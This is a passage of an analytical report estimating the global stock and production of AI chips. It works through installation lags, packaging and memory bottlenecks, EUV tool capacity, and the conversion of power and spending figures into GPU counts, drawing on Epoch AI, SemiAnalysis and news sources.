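Customs records are therefore better evidence of where the chips went than of how many exist. A more useful check on the total is to calculate how much silicon, packaging and memory the estimated number of chips would have required and compare that with what suppliers could have produced. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists this among the uses of its component data.

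### Chips sold and chips running

Sales figures overstate the computing power that developers can use at any moment. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that still has to build it into servers. The servers then have to reach a data centre, and technicians have to install and connect them.

By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100e. If each chip takes one quarter to start running after it is sold, only the chips sold by the end of September were running at that point, which Epoch AI estimates at about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, only the 12 million sold by the end of June were running.

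The lag matters this much because the stock grows so quickly. As an approximation:

share of chips running = 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)^(lag in years)

The stock roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, a one-quarter lag means 76% of the chips are running, and a two-quarter lag means 58% are. If the stock grew by only 20% a year, 91% would be running even with a two-quarter lag.

There is little direct evidence on the lag. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI uses a range of one and a half to six months. Problems with a new generation of chips can also delay the whole industry. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many Blackwell installations for months after the servers had arrived.

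Assuming the same lag for every chip can also mislead, because some chips start work much sooner than others. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips wait a year in storage and the rest start almost immediately. If the stock triples every year, applying a one-year lag to all of it would suggest that a third of the chips are running. The true share would be 56%, because a third of the chips delivered in the past year, which make up two-thirds of the stock, would also be running.

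If long installation delays persisted across the industry, sales would eventually fall, because customers have little reason to keep buying chips they can't install. Strong sales over several quarters are therefore some evidence that most of the earlier chips are in use.

### Retired chips

Epoch AI doesn't subtract worn-out or replaced chips from its total. AI chips probably last three to six years, so some of the older ones are already out of use. But the Nvidia and Google chips in Epoch AI's data up to the end of 2023 come to only about 1.6 million H100e. Even if every one of them had stopped working, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would fall by only 8%.

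Owners also have good reason to keep old chips running while computing power is scarce. In the podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel discusses why an H100 is worth more now than it was three years ago.

Chip retirement would matter more if growth slowed. Chips more than four years old make up about 2% of everything ever sold when the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, but they would make up 20% if it grew 1.5-fold a year. A forecast for the 2030s would have to subtract them if it assumed slower growth.

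### The current total and its growth

Published totals have risen quickly, partly because new sales data keep arriving. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100e. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the servers and buildings around them. The total was about 20 million once the data covered all of 2025.

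According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian press report on Epoch AI's findings, the computing power of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Since the total in mid-2025 was about 12 million H100e, this implies about 31 million in mid-2026, half of it from Blackwell chips. At the same pace, the total would reach about 50 million at the end of 2026, with perhaps 40 million running.

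Epoch AI has published two growth rates that seem to conflict. In January 2026 it reported that computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026 it reported that new capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI calculated both rates from the chips sold each quarter, so the difference between them does not show that the stock grows faster than sales.

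The main difference is the starting date. In 2023, when demand for H100s took off after the release of ChatGPT, quarterly sales of computing power grew roughly sixfold. Combining that year with two years of 2.5-fold growth gives:

6 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 37.5, or about 3.3-fold a year over three years

The January figure also used data that still overcounted Trainium2 chips, but this had a much smaller effect than the 2023 surge.

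The stock has grown at a similar rate to sales. When sales grow by a steady factor each year, the stock eventually grows by the same factor. After a surge in sales like that of 2023, the stock grows faster than sales until it catches up, which is why it tripled in 2025 while sales grew 2.7-fold. By mid-2026 the stock's growth had slowed to 2.6-fold, close to the 2.5-fold growth in sales.

Over a few years, the choice of growth rate matters more than any error in the current count. A stock of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would reach about 310 million by the end of 2028 if it grew 2.5-fold a year, and about 720 million if it grew 3.3-fold. The slower rate is better for forecasting, because using the faster one means assuming that the surge of 2023 will keep recurring.

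Projections of the number of chips also depend on the starting date and the unit. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 newspaper article by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, cites Epoch AI for about 20 million AI chips in data centres, doubling every nine months to reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. If the 20 million are H100e sold by the end of 2025, four doublings by the end of 2028 would give 320 million.

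The nine-month doubling refers to computing power. The number of physical chips grows more slowly because each generation is faster. For example, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their computing power doubled to 2 million H100e.

Growth may be slowing further. Epoch AI found some signs of this in the data since 2024, but they weren't statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

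## Projecting chip production from wafers, packaging, memory and lithography

Past sales show how fast the stock of chips has grown. To forecast future sales, which depend on factory capacity, analysts estimate how much each stage of production can deliver and convert that into a number of finished chips.

TSMC prints dozens of copies of the processor die on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, and cuts them apart. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make wafers of ordinary computer memory (DRAM), cut them up and stack the pieces to form HBM. TSMC then mounts the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a packaging process called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that TSMC finishes the processor wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold and starts packaging about eight weeks before the sale.

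The B300, which made up most of Nvidia's Blackwell sales by late 2025, can serve as an example for every stage. It has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks.

### Converting each stage into chips

For processor wafers, the conversion is:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

Yield is the share of output that works. Packaging yield matters because a failed package ruins the dies inside it. The largest die a lithography machine can print is 26 by 33 mm, and Blackwell's dies are close to that size. About 64 dies of that size fit on a wafer with a 3 mm margin at its edge. Epoch AI puts typical die yields at 50–85%, with lower yields for large dies because a single flaw spoils more silicon. At 70%, a wafer gives about 45 good dies, enough for 22 B300s.

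TSMC doesn't publish wafer counts, so Epoch AI divides its revenue from each manufacturing process by an estimated price per wafer. TSMC names its processes in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones, and Blackwell belongs to the 5-nm family. That family brought in $10.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or 576,000 wafers at $17,500 each:

576,000 × 64 × 70% × 98% ÷ 2 ≈ 12.6 million B300s

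The method seems fairly accurate. For 3-nm wafers, Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2025 were 4–13% above those of SemiAnalysis.

Packaging capacity also comes in wafers, but these are the wafers that TSMC cuts into interposers:

chips = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

The number of packages per wafer depends on the layout. Two dies placed together measure 52 by 33 mm. An HBM stack is about 11 mm wide, so a column of four on either side brings the B300's interposer to roughly 52 by 55 mm, and 16 of those fit on a wafer. A yield of 98% is reasonable, since Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reported a figure above that. Analysts' year-end estimates imply that TSMC could process about 200,000 CoWoS wafers in the last quarter of 2025:

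200,000 × 16 × 98% ≈ 3.1 million B300s

This layout leaves little space between the parts. If only 14 packages fit, the result falls to 2.7 million.

For memory, the conversion is simply the total supply of HBM divided by the amount in each chip. An H100 has five working stacks of 16 gigabytes, according to SemiAnalysis, or 80 gigabytes in all. A B300 has 288. Epoch AI estimates that HBM sales came to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At $13.50 a gigabyte, the middle of a range that Epoch AI used for an older type of HBM, that gives:

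$11.2 billion ÷ $13.50 ÷ 288 × 98% ≈ 2.8 million B300s

| Input, last quarter of 2025 | B300s it would allow |
|---|---|
| 5-nm wafers | 12.6 million |
| CoWoS packaging | 3.1 million |
| HBM | 2.8 million |

Memory allows the fewest chips, but the estimate for packaging is too close to be sure which of the two is the binding constraint. If HBM cost $12 a gigabyte, there would be enough for 3.2 million chips, and packaging would become the constraint. It is much more certain that processor wafers are not the constraint, because they allow about four times as many chips as either memory or packaging, and no plausible yield or price would close that gap.

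The computing power of 2.8 million B300s equals 7 million H100e. Actual sales in the first half of 2026, when most of these chips would have reached customers, averaged about 5.5 million H100e a quarter. Some of the difference comes from treating every chip as a B300. The H200, for instance, has 141 gigabytes of memory per H100e, while the B300 has only 115.

### How the bottleneck moved

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American AI chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used 98–99% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and their estimated share fell to about 85% for the rest of 2025. Their estimated share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% at the end of 2025.

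When the companies an analyst tracks have a low share of supply, other companies may have bought the rest, so the 2024 figure for HBM doesn't mean that a third of the supply went unused. Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect that December, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them about 7 million stacks that month.

The four designers used only about 10% of advanced processor wafers in 2025. TSMC's production lines were busy, but mostly with chips for phones and computers, and AI companies could outbid the buyers of those chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) therefore describes logic (processor silicon) as a softer constraint than memory or packaging.

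That changed in 2026, as Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all moved to TSMC's 3-nm process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will take just under 60% of 3-nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Once AI companies have nearly all the wafers, they can't get more by outbidding phone makers. TSMC can't add capacity quickly either, because it has run short of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that hold the machines. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to fall short of demand for two years.

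The scarcest input changed from packaging to memory to processor wafers in about two years. A projection of chip production based only on CoWoS packaging capacity would have been right in early 2025 but too high by the end of that year.

### The memory shortage

Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. Patel explains that they started again only after prices rose. A factory takes about two years to build, so he expects new ones to add little before late 2027 or 2028. All three HBM suppliers have effectively sold out. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines for them.

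Demand for memory is also growing faster than the number of chips. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200. Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, has about four times as much as Rubin but only twice as many processor dies, so each die will need about twice as much HBM. According to Epoch AI, memory made up 63% of what the four designers spent on chip components by late 2025, up from 52% in early 2024.

One way to get more HBM is to make less memory for phones and computers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free about 27.7 billion gigabits of ordinary memory, nearly 80% of the HBM that the industry needs in 2026. But a gigabit of HBM takes up three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabit of ordinary memory:

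80% ÷ 3 ≈ 27%, and 80% ÷ 4 = 20%

The freed capacity would therefore supply only a fifth to a quarter of the year's HBM, and less if the fall in shipments is smaller. Chiam and colleagues expect shipments to fall 10–15%. In the same month, Patel said that SemiAnalysis expected smartphone sales to drop 27% in 2026, from 1.1 billion to 800 million. Phones are only part of the consumer market, but these forecasts from one firm differ enough to change the estimate of how much memory is available for AI.

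Memory makers also have less reason now to switch production to HBM, because the shortage has raised the price of ordinary memory so much that its profit margins match or exceed those on HBM at contracted prices. Chip designers would probably have to pay more to get a larger share of that production.

They can't easily do without HBM, either. A chip exchanges data with its memory through connections along its edges, where space is limited. Patel calculates that one stack of HBM4, the type in Rubin, moves about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory using the same length of edge would move 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

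The same figures give a rough memory ceiling for 2026. If 27.7 billion gigabits is 80% of HBM demand, the total is about 34.6 billion gigabits, or 4.3 billion gigabytes. That is enough for 15 million B300s, or about 37 million H100e. This ceiling is about a quarter higher than the roughly 30 million H100e that the world's stock of AI chips would gain in 2026 if it kept growing at its recent pace.

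### Packaging growth, planned and reported

CoWoS offers a chance to compare a plan with what followed. In 2024 Epoch AI reported that TSMC expected to reach 33,000–35,000 wafers a month by the end of that year and to expand by 60% a year through 2026:

34,000 × 1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 87,000 wafers a month

Reports from 2026 all give higher figures. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of more than 106,000 wafers a month in 2026. A Taiwanese newspaper put the figure above 130,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026). In July, TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reported that the brokerage Mizuho had raised its forecast from 120,000 to 140,000.

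These numbers are 20–60% above the plan and imply that capacity grew by roughly 75–100% a year. But they are supply-chain rumours and analysts' guesses, and TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity. In October 2026 it kept its capital budget for the year at $60–64 billion and promised to ensure enough CoWoS capacity for its customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Even the lowest of the rumoured numbers is well above the planned 87,000, so that plan was probably too low.

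For 2027, Tom's Hardware cites a target of 227,000 wafers a month, and the Taiwanese newspaper expects more than 200,000. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributes a similar number to "market chatter". Their agreement isn't strong evidence, because the reports may come from the same few equipment suppliers.

UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports that the research firm DIGITIMES forecasts demand of 2.165 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, or 180,000 a month. The monthly figure is an average over the year, so it looks lower than year-end capacity. If capacity climbed steadily from 130,000 wafers a month to 227,000, the average would also be about 180,000. Confusing year-end capacity with yearly output could cause an error of a quarter.

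Wafer counts also don't reflect changes in the size and computing power of the chips. By the same layout method, a CoWoS wafer holds about 30 H100s but only 16 B300s. Each B300 has more computing power, so the wafer still yields 40 H100e instead of 30. In the DIGITIMES forecast, TSMC packages 85.8% of 26 million AI chips in 2027, or only about ten per wafer. Packages are getting larger, and server processors now use some of the wafers too. Applying the B300's 16 packages per wafer to 2027 would overestimate the number of chips by more than half.

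It is unclear how scarce packaging is now. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the constraint was easing and that TSMC had no reason to build more packaging capacity than its processor wafers could fill. By July, TSMC's chief executive was calling capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Testing may be adding to the problem. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper and that a Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

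The price of packaging is unlikely to deter buyers. Packaging a B300 costs about $1,100 at Epoch AI's estimate of $17,000 per wafer. The 20% increase that TSMC is reportedly considering would add about $200 to a chip that sells for about $40,000.

### Patel's lithography estimate

Processor and memory factories both depend on EUV tools, which print the finest layers of a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. In March 2026 Patel used the number of these tools to estimate how many AI chips the world could make in 2030, measured in gigawatts of data centre capacity.

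He started with one gigawatt of Rubin chips. By his estimate, it takes about 55,000 3-nm wafers, 6,000 5-nm wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. A 3-nm wafer has about 20 layers that need EUV and passes through a tool once for each:

55,000 wafers × 20 passes = 1.1 million passes

With the other wafers, Patel puts the total at about 2 million. The remaining 0.9 million passes come to about five for each 5-nm or DRAM wafer. He then assumed that a tool processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

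75 × 8,760 hours × 90% ≈ 590,000 passes a year

2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 tools per gigawatt

Patel rounded this to 3.5. He counted 250–300 tools already in factories and expected ASML to add about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. That makes roughly 700 tools by 2030:

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts a year

This is the capacity that one year's chips could fill, not the total in operation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would use about a quarter of that capacity.

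EUV tools are cheap compared with the data centres they make possible. Patel prices the 3.5 tools needed for a gigawatt data centre at about $1.2 billion, and the data centre itself at about $50 billion. AI companies could easily afford more tools, so a shortage would come from how slowly ASML can build them.

### Testing the inputs

The 55,000 wafers are hard to check from outside. Chiam and colleagues estimate that about 109,000 3-nm wafers, 25% of those intended for smartphones in 2026, could make 0.7 million Rubin GPUs. At that rate, 55,000 wafers would make about 350,000 GPUs, and a gigawatt would give each GPU 2.9 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. That is plausible, but the check isn't independent, because Chiam and colleagues also work for SemiAnalysis.

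The wafers-per-gigawatt estimate also implies only 6.4 GPUs per wafer, whereas two large dies per GPU at a 70% yield would allow 22. The difference may be partly because Rubin systems contain other 3-nm chips, including the main processor and the network switches, and lower yields could also contribute. If these don't account for the whole difference, the true number of wafers per gigawatt is lower and the ceiling is higher.

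Tool speed is the weakest input. ASML's current model, the NXE:3800E, can process more than 220 wafers an hour according to van Gerven, about three times Patel's figure. At 220 an hour, 700 tools would support almost 600 gigawatts a year.

But factories rarely reach the rated speed. ASML quotes it for an exposure dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, and layers that need a higher dose take longer. ASML lists an older model, the NXE:3400C, at 170 wafers an hour for a dose of 20 and 135 for a dose of 30, so each extra millijoule adds about half a second per wafer. If that rate holds at higher doses, the older tool would slow to 75 wafers an hour at a dose of about 70.

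Patel's speed is therefore believable for an old tool on a demanding layer, but probably too low as an average for 2030, when most tools will be newer. He didn't explain how he arrived at it. If the average were 150 wafers an hour, the ceiling would double to 400 gigawatts.

Patel also said that, for simplicity, he was leaving out future improvements. Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output by 50%* (2026) reports that ASML has developed a brighter light source that would raise the rated speed to about 330 wafers an hour by 2030. The ceiling would be 300 gigawatts if every tool became 50% faster, or 214 gigawatts if only the 100 tools delivered in 2030 did.

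ASML takes each lithography tool apart for shipping, and reassembling and testing it at the customer's factory takes many months. Tools delivered in 2030 would therefore contribute little that year, and leaving them out lowers the ceiling to about 170 gigawatts.

The larger correction is for phones, computers and other products that need advanced chips. Patel acknowledged that AI won't get all of the EUV tools' output. AI's 86% share of 3-nm wafers in 2027 is for only one process, and he said consumer devices still accounted for more than half of memory demand. If AI got half of all EUV capacity, the ceiling would be 100 gigawatts.

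| Change to Patel's estimate | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 200 |
| AI gets half of the tools' output | 100 |
| Tools delivered in 2030 don't count | 170 |
| Every tool is 50% faster | 300 |
| Tools average 150 wafers an hour | 400 |

Some of these changes would offset each other. For example, if tools processed 150 wafers an hour and half of their output went to AI, the ceiling would again be 200 gigawatts. Given the evidence, a range of 100 to 400 gigawatts seems reasonable, so the estimate is good to within about a factor of two.

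Chipmakers could also get around the limit by using older processes. The podcast's host suggested making AI chips in 7-nm factories, which can use an earlier kind of lithography, and guessed that this might add 50 to 100 gigawatts. Patel agreed that this could happen if computing power became scarce enough, but argued that the chips would be much worse than their rated speeds suggest. Smaller transistors put more computing power on each die, so less data has to cross the slow links between chips.

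His main example was that Blackwell can run certain models about 20 times as fast as Hopper, although its rated speed is only two to three times as high. This is weak evidence about old factories, because TSMC makes both chips on versions of the same process, and designers could apply some of Blackwell's improvements to a new 7-nm chip. The better objection is that older processes use more electricity per operation, so an extra gigawatt of 7-nm chips would add less computing power than an extra gigawatt of Rubin chips.

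### ASML's production plans

ASML's plans have grown since Patel's interview. It started 2026 expecting to make at least 60 EUV tools that year (Jacobs, 2026, *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*), somewhat fewer than Patel's 70. It sold 17 in the third quarter, a rate of 68 a year.

In July, ASML said it would raise capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85 of its standard EUV tools (Jacob, *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*, 2026). It was also studying another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110 (ANP, *ASML breidt productiecapaciteit uit om aan grote vraag te voldoen*). By October it was looking for ways to add perhaps a dozen more (Khaleej Times, *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, 2026).

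ASML therefore expects to pass Patel's 2030 figure in 2028. But its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). TSMC, ASML's largest customer, had said in July that it didn't expect equipment supply to hold back its expansion, so any shortage may fall mostly on other chipmakers.

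Patel doubted that ASML could expand much faster and saw its suppliers as the constraint, above all Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors. Each tool needs about 18 mirrors, made by a small number of highly specialised workers, and Patel said Zeiss had not tried to expand on a large scale. Fouquet denied in October that Zeiss or any other supplier was the limiting factor. A month earlier, JPMorgan analysts had met ASML's finance chief and concluded that the limit was how fast ASML could assemble the tools, according to Sterling's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*.

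ASML knows its suppliers better than Patel does, though it also has reason to reassure investors. The two claims may not conflict. Fouquet was discussing plans for about 110 to 120 tools a year, while Patel argued that the industry needs a couple of hundred, and Zeiss might be able to support the lower number but not the higher one.

If assembly is the limit, ASML can raise output fairly soon. It is trying to cut the time to build a tool from 22 weeks to 15 or 16, partly by shortening tests, so the same factory space could turn out about 40% more tools. Beyond that it needs new buildings, and the first phase of its new campus in Eindhoven won't open until 2029.

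The higher plans raise Patel's ceiling only modestly, because most of the tools running in 2030 will be ones that ASML has already delivered or plans to deliver by 2028. If ASML makes 60 tools in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 122 a year from 2028 to 2030, there will be about 790 including existing tools, enough for 225 gigawatts a year by Patel's method. If production instead grew by another 30% a year after 2028, ASML would make about 206 tools in 2030, twice what Patel expected, but the ceiling would rise only to about 260 gigawatts a year.

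## Turning gigawatts and dollars into GPU counts

Companies rarely say how many AI chips they use, but they often announce how much power their data centres can draw or how much they are spending. Either figure gives a chip count:

number of chips = power capacity ÷ power per chip

number of chips = spending ÷ cost per chip

Each GPU needs a share of a server, a network, a cooling system and a building, and the usual mistake is to leave these out by dividing by the power or price of the chip alone.

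### Watts per chip

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 W. A standard server with eight of them draws 1,275 W per GPU, according to Epoch AI, and other computing equipment raises that to about 1,450 W. This is the chip's IT power. Cooling and electrical losses add roughly another 17%, which gives the 1,700 W that Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* uses. For the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B:

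16,000 chips × 1,700 W ≈ 27 MW

Someone who divided 27 MW by 700 W would count 39,000 chips, 2.4 times too many.

The table shows how many GPUs one gigawatt of IT power can run. The Rubin row is rougher than the others because it uses the 2.9 kilowatts per GPU implied by SemiAnalysis's wafer estimates.

| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips per gigawatt | H100e per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 930 W | 1.08 million | 0.35 million |
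| H100 | 1,450 W | 0.69 million | 0.69 million |
| Trainium2 | 870 W | 1.15 million | 0.75 million |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2,090 W | 0.48 million | 1.2 million |
| Rubin | 2,900 W | 0.35 million | 3 million |

A gigawatt of Rubin chips has more than four times the 8-bit computing power of a gigawatt of H100s, so gigawatts are a poor guide to computing power unless you also know which chips are being used.

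### Rated capacity and average draw

A data centre's rated capacity is the most power it can draw. Its average draw is much lower, because servers aren't always busy and owners often secure more power than they need at first. Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, says the data centres it serves use 60% of their capacity on average, and experts told Epoch AI that 40–50% was typical.

Global figures show the same gap. In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That is an average of 114 GW over the year's 8,760 hours. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reports that the IEA also expects capacity to double from 120 GW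 to 240 GW by then, so average use would be less than half of capacity.

Confusing average power draw with rated capacity can easily cause a twofold error. Suppose a campus uses 4.4 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 500 MW. At 1,700 W per chip, that works out to about 290,000 H100s. If the campus draws only half its rated capacity on average, it has room for about 590,000.

AI data centres probably run closer to their limits than ordinary ones. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, assumed 70% utilisation when it converted AI's average power consumption into capacity. At 70%, the same campus would have about 420,000 H100s.

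### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI reported 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If the 1.9 GW is IT power, it could run 1.3 million H100s, or enough Blackwells to match 2.3 million H100s.

To estimate the mix, Epoch AI assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling, with a delay of up to six months for installation. That gives about three Hoppers for every two Blackwells, or 945,000 H100e per gigawatt:

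1.9 GW × 945,000 ≈ 1.8 million H100e

The full model, which also includes A100s and several corrections, gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25–2.19 million. The low end mostly reflects a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI's figure includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI thinks this unlikely, partly because it would mean OpenAI had only about 1 million H100e.

OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing provides a check. It rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. If it grew steadily, OpenAI was spending at a rate of about $24 billion a year by December. Epoch AI's spending model gives 1.64 million H100e, which implies a rental price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour:

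$24.4 billion ÷ (8,760 hours × $1.70) ≈ 1.64 million H100e

The two methods start from different disclosures, so their agreement is good evidence for the total. They agree less well for the end of 2024, where the spending model gives 506,000 H100e and the power model gives 384,000.

The two methods' estimates differ more for Anthropic. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. That converts to roughly 1.2 million H100e. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. With steady growth and the same $1.70 price, its spending would have paid for only about 0.7 million H100e.

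The higher number is more believable. The two Amazon campuses that serve Anthropic probably gave it 500,000–700,000 H100e of Trainium chips, and it also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs from Amazon and Google. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year. Trainium chips and TPUs are also cheaper to rent than Nvidia's, so a price based on one company's chips can be badly wrong for another's.

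### Power for the largest run of 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI projected how much power a training run of 2e29 FLOP would need in 2030. Such a run is 5,000 times the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, but three trends reduce the power it needs. Chips were becoming about 28% more energy-efficient each year, which compounds to roughly fourfold by 2030. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the work per watt. And if runs kept getting 20% longer each year, they would last three times as long, so each would need a third as many chips:

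4 × 2 × 3 = 24

5,000 ÷ 24 × 27 MW ≈ 6 GW

You can check this by counting chips. A six-month run of 2e29 FLOP needs about 16 million H100s at 8 bits, and at 1,700 W each they would draw 27 GW. Chips four times as efficient would cut this to about 7 GW, and also extending the run to seven months would cut it to 6 GW.

Rubin may already be efficient enough. About 1.8 million Rubin packages match the 8-bit performance of 16 million H100s and would draw a little over 5 GW, or about 6 GW with cooling. If chips keep improving until 2030, the same run will need less power than Epoch AI projected.

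Other projections are higher, mainly because they assume larger runs. EPRI calculated the yearly growth in power as:

power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × growth in run length)

The projection assumed that each year compute would grow 4.2-fold, efficiency would rise by 33–52% and run length would increase by 10–20%. Power would then grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, taking the largest run from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 4–16 GW by 2030.

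The study projected that run lengths would grow more slowly than before, since many runs already lasted more than 100 days. It also started from bigger models. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 4e26 FLOP to train. Growing 4.2-fold a year for five years from there leads to about 5e29 FLOP, 2.5 times as much as the run in the 2024 projection.

The top of the range depends on developers responding to shorter runs by building bigger clusters. If they instead accept slower growth in compute, the lower end is more likely.

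*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, another Epoch AI study, projected the power of the largest cluster, whether or not a developer uses all of it for one run. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, the study found that on current trends the leading system in June 2030 would need 9 GW, 2 million chips and $200 billion. The power figure matches a doubling every year for five years from xAI's Colossus, which was at about 300 MW in 2025. Dividing that figure by the number of chips gives 4.5 kW per chip, three times as much as in Colossus.

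The three projections shouldn't count as independent support for one another, because Epoch AI contributed to all of them and each extrapolates from past growth. They estimate how much power developers would want, and Epoch AI notes that the 4–16 GW forecast doesn't model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power.

### What a gigawatt costs

Patel's figure of $50 billion for a gigawatt data centre includes the chips. In 2025, EPRI estimated that $371 billion could buy about 10 GW, or $37 billion per gigawatt. It assumed that half the money would go to chips and that a B200 would cost $30,000–40,000 and draw about 2,000 W. Patel's figure is probably higher partly because it includes newer, more expensive chips.

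The IEA's November outlook implies a similar cost. The agency expects another $4 trillion of investment and 120 GW of new capacity by 2030, or $33 billion per gigawatt. A quarter of that capacity is for ordinary data centres, which cost less to fill.

Renting a gigawatt of compute costs about $10–13 billion a year, according to figures in Patel's interview. At 0.69 million H100s per gigawatt, that is $1.65–2.15 per chip-hour. Patel puts the cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years, and says some AI companies have recently agreed to pay up to $2.40.

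| What $1 billion buys | H100e |
|---|---|
| Blackwell chips alone, at $40,000 each | 62,000 |
| 27 MW of finished Blackwell data centre, at $37 billion per gigawatt | 33,000 |
| 20 MW of finished Rubin data centre, at $50 billion per gigawatt | 61,000 |
| One year's rent of H100s at $2 an hour | 57,000 |

The rental price is the hardest of these to estimate, because it depends on when the customer signed the contract. Patel would expect an H100 to rent for about $1 an hour in 2026 if there were no shortage of new chips, since newer chips do more work per dollar. The shortage has pushed the price up. A billion dollars a year rents 82,000 H100s at $1.40 an hour but only 48,000 at $2.40.

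Mixing up purchase and rental prices causes a larger error. Patel's interviewer took the $600 billion that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft were expected to invest in 2026, compared it with yearly rental prices, and got close to 50 GW. But capital spending pays for buildings and equipment that last for years. Dividing the $600 billion by the purchase cost of $50 billion per gigawatt gives 12 GW.

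Even that assumes the money buys capacity in the same year. Patel says a large part of Google's $180 billion budget goes to deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, construction for 2027 and other early payments. Some capacity that opened in 2026 was paid for in 2025.

Patel expected the United States to add about 20 GW in 2026, and the chip count supports this. The world's stock of AI chips was on course to grow by about 30 million H100e that year, which would need 25 GW if the new chips were all Blackwells. Patel estimated that more than 70% of AI data centres are in the United States, and if the same share of the new chips went there, they would need more than 17.5 GW.

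Money limits how much further this can grow. Capital spending by the largest technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* expected it to rise another 75% in 2026. That would bring it to $700 billion, enough for about 14 GW. The five biggest spenders were already on track to spend more than their operations bring in, and the IEA concludes that the build-out now depends heavily on outside funding.

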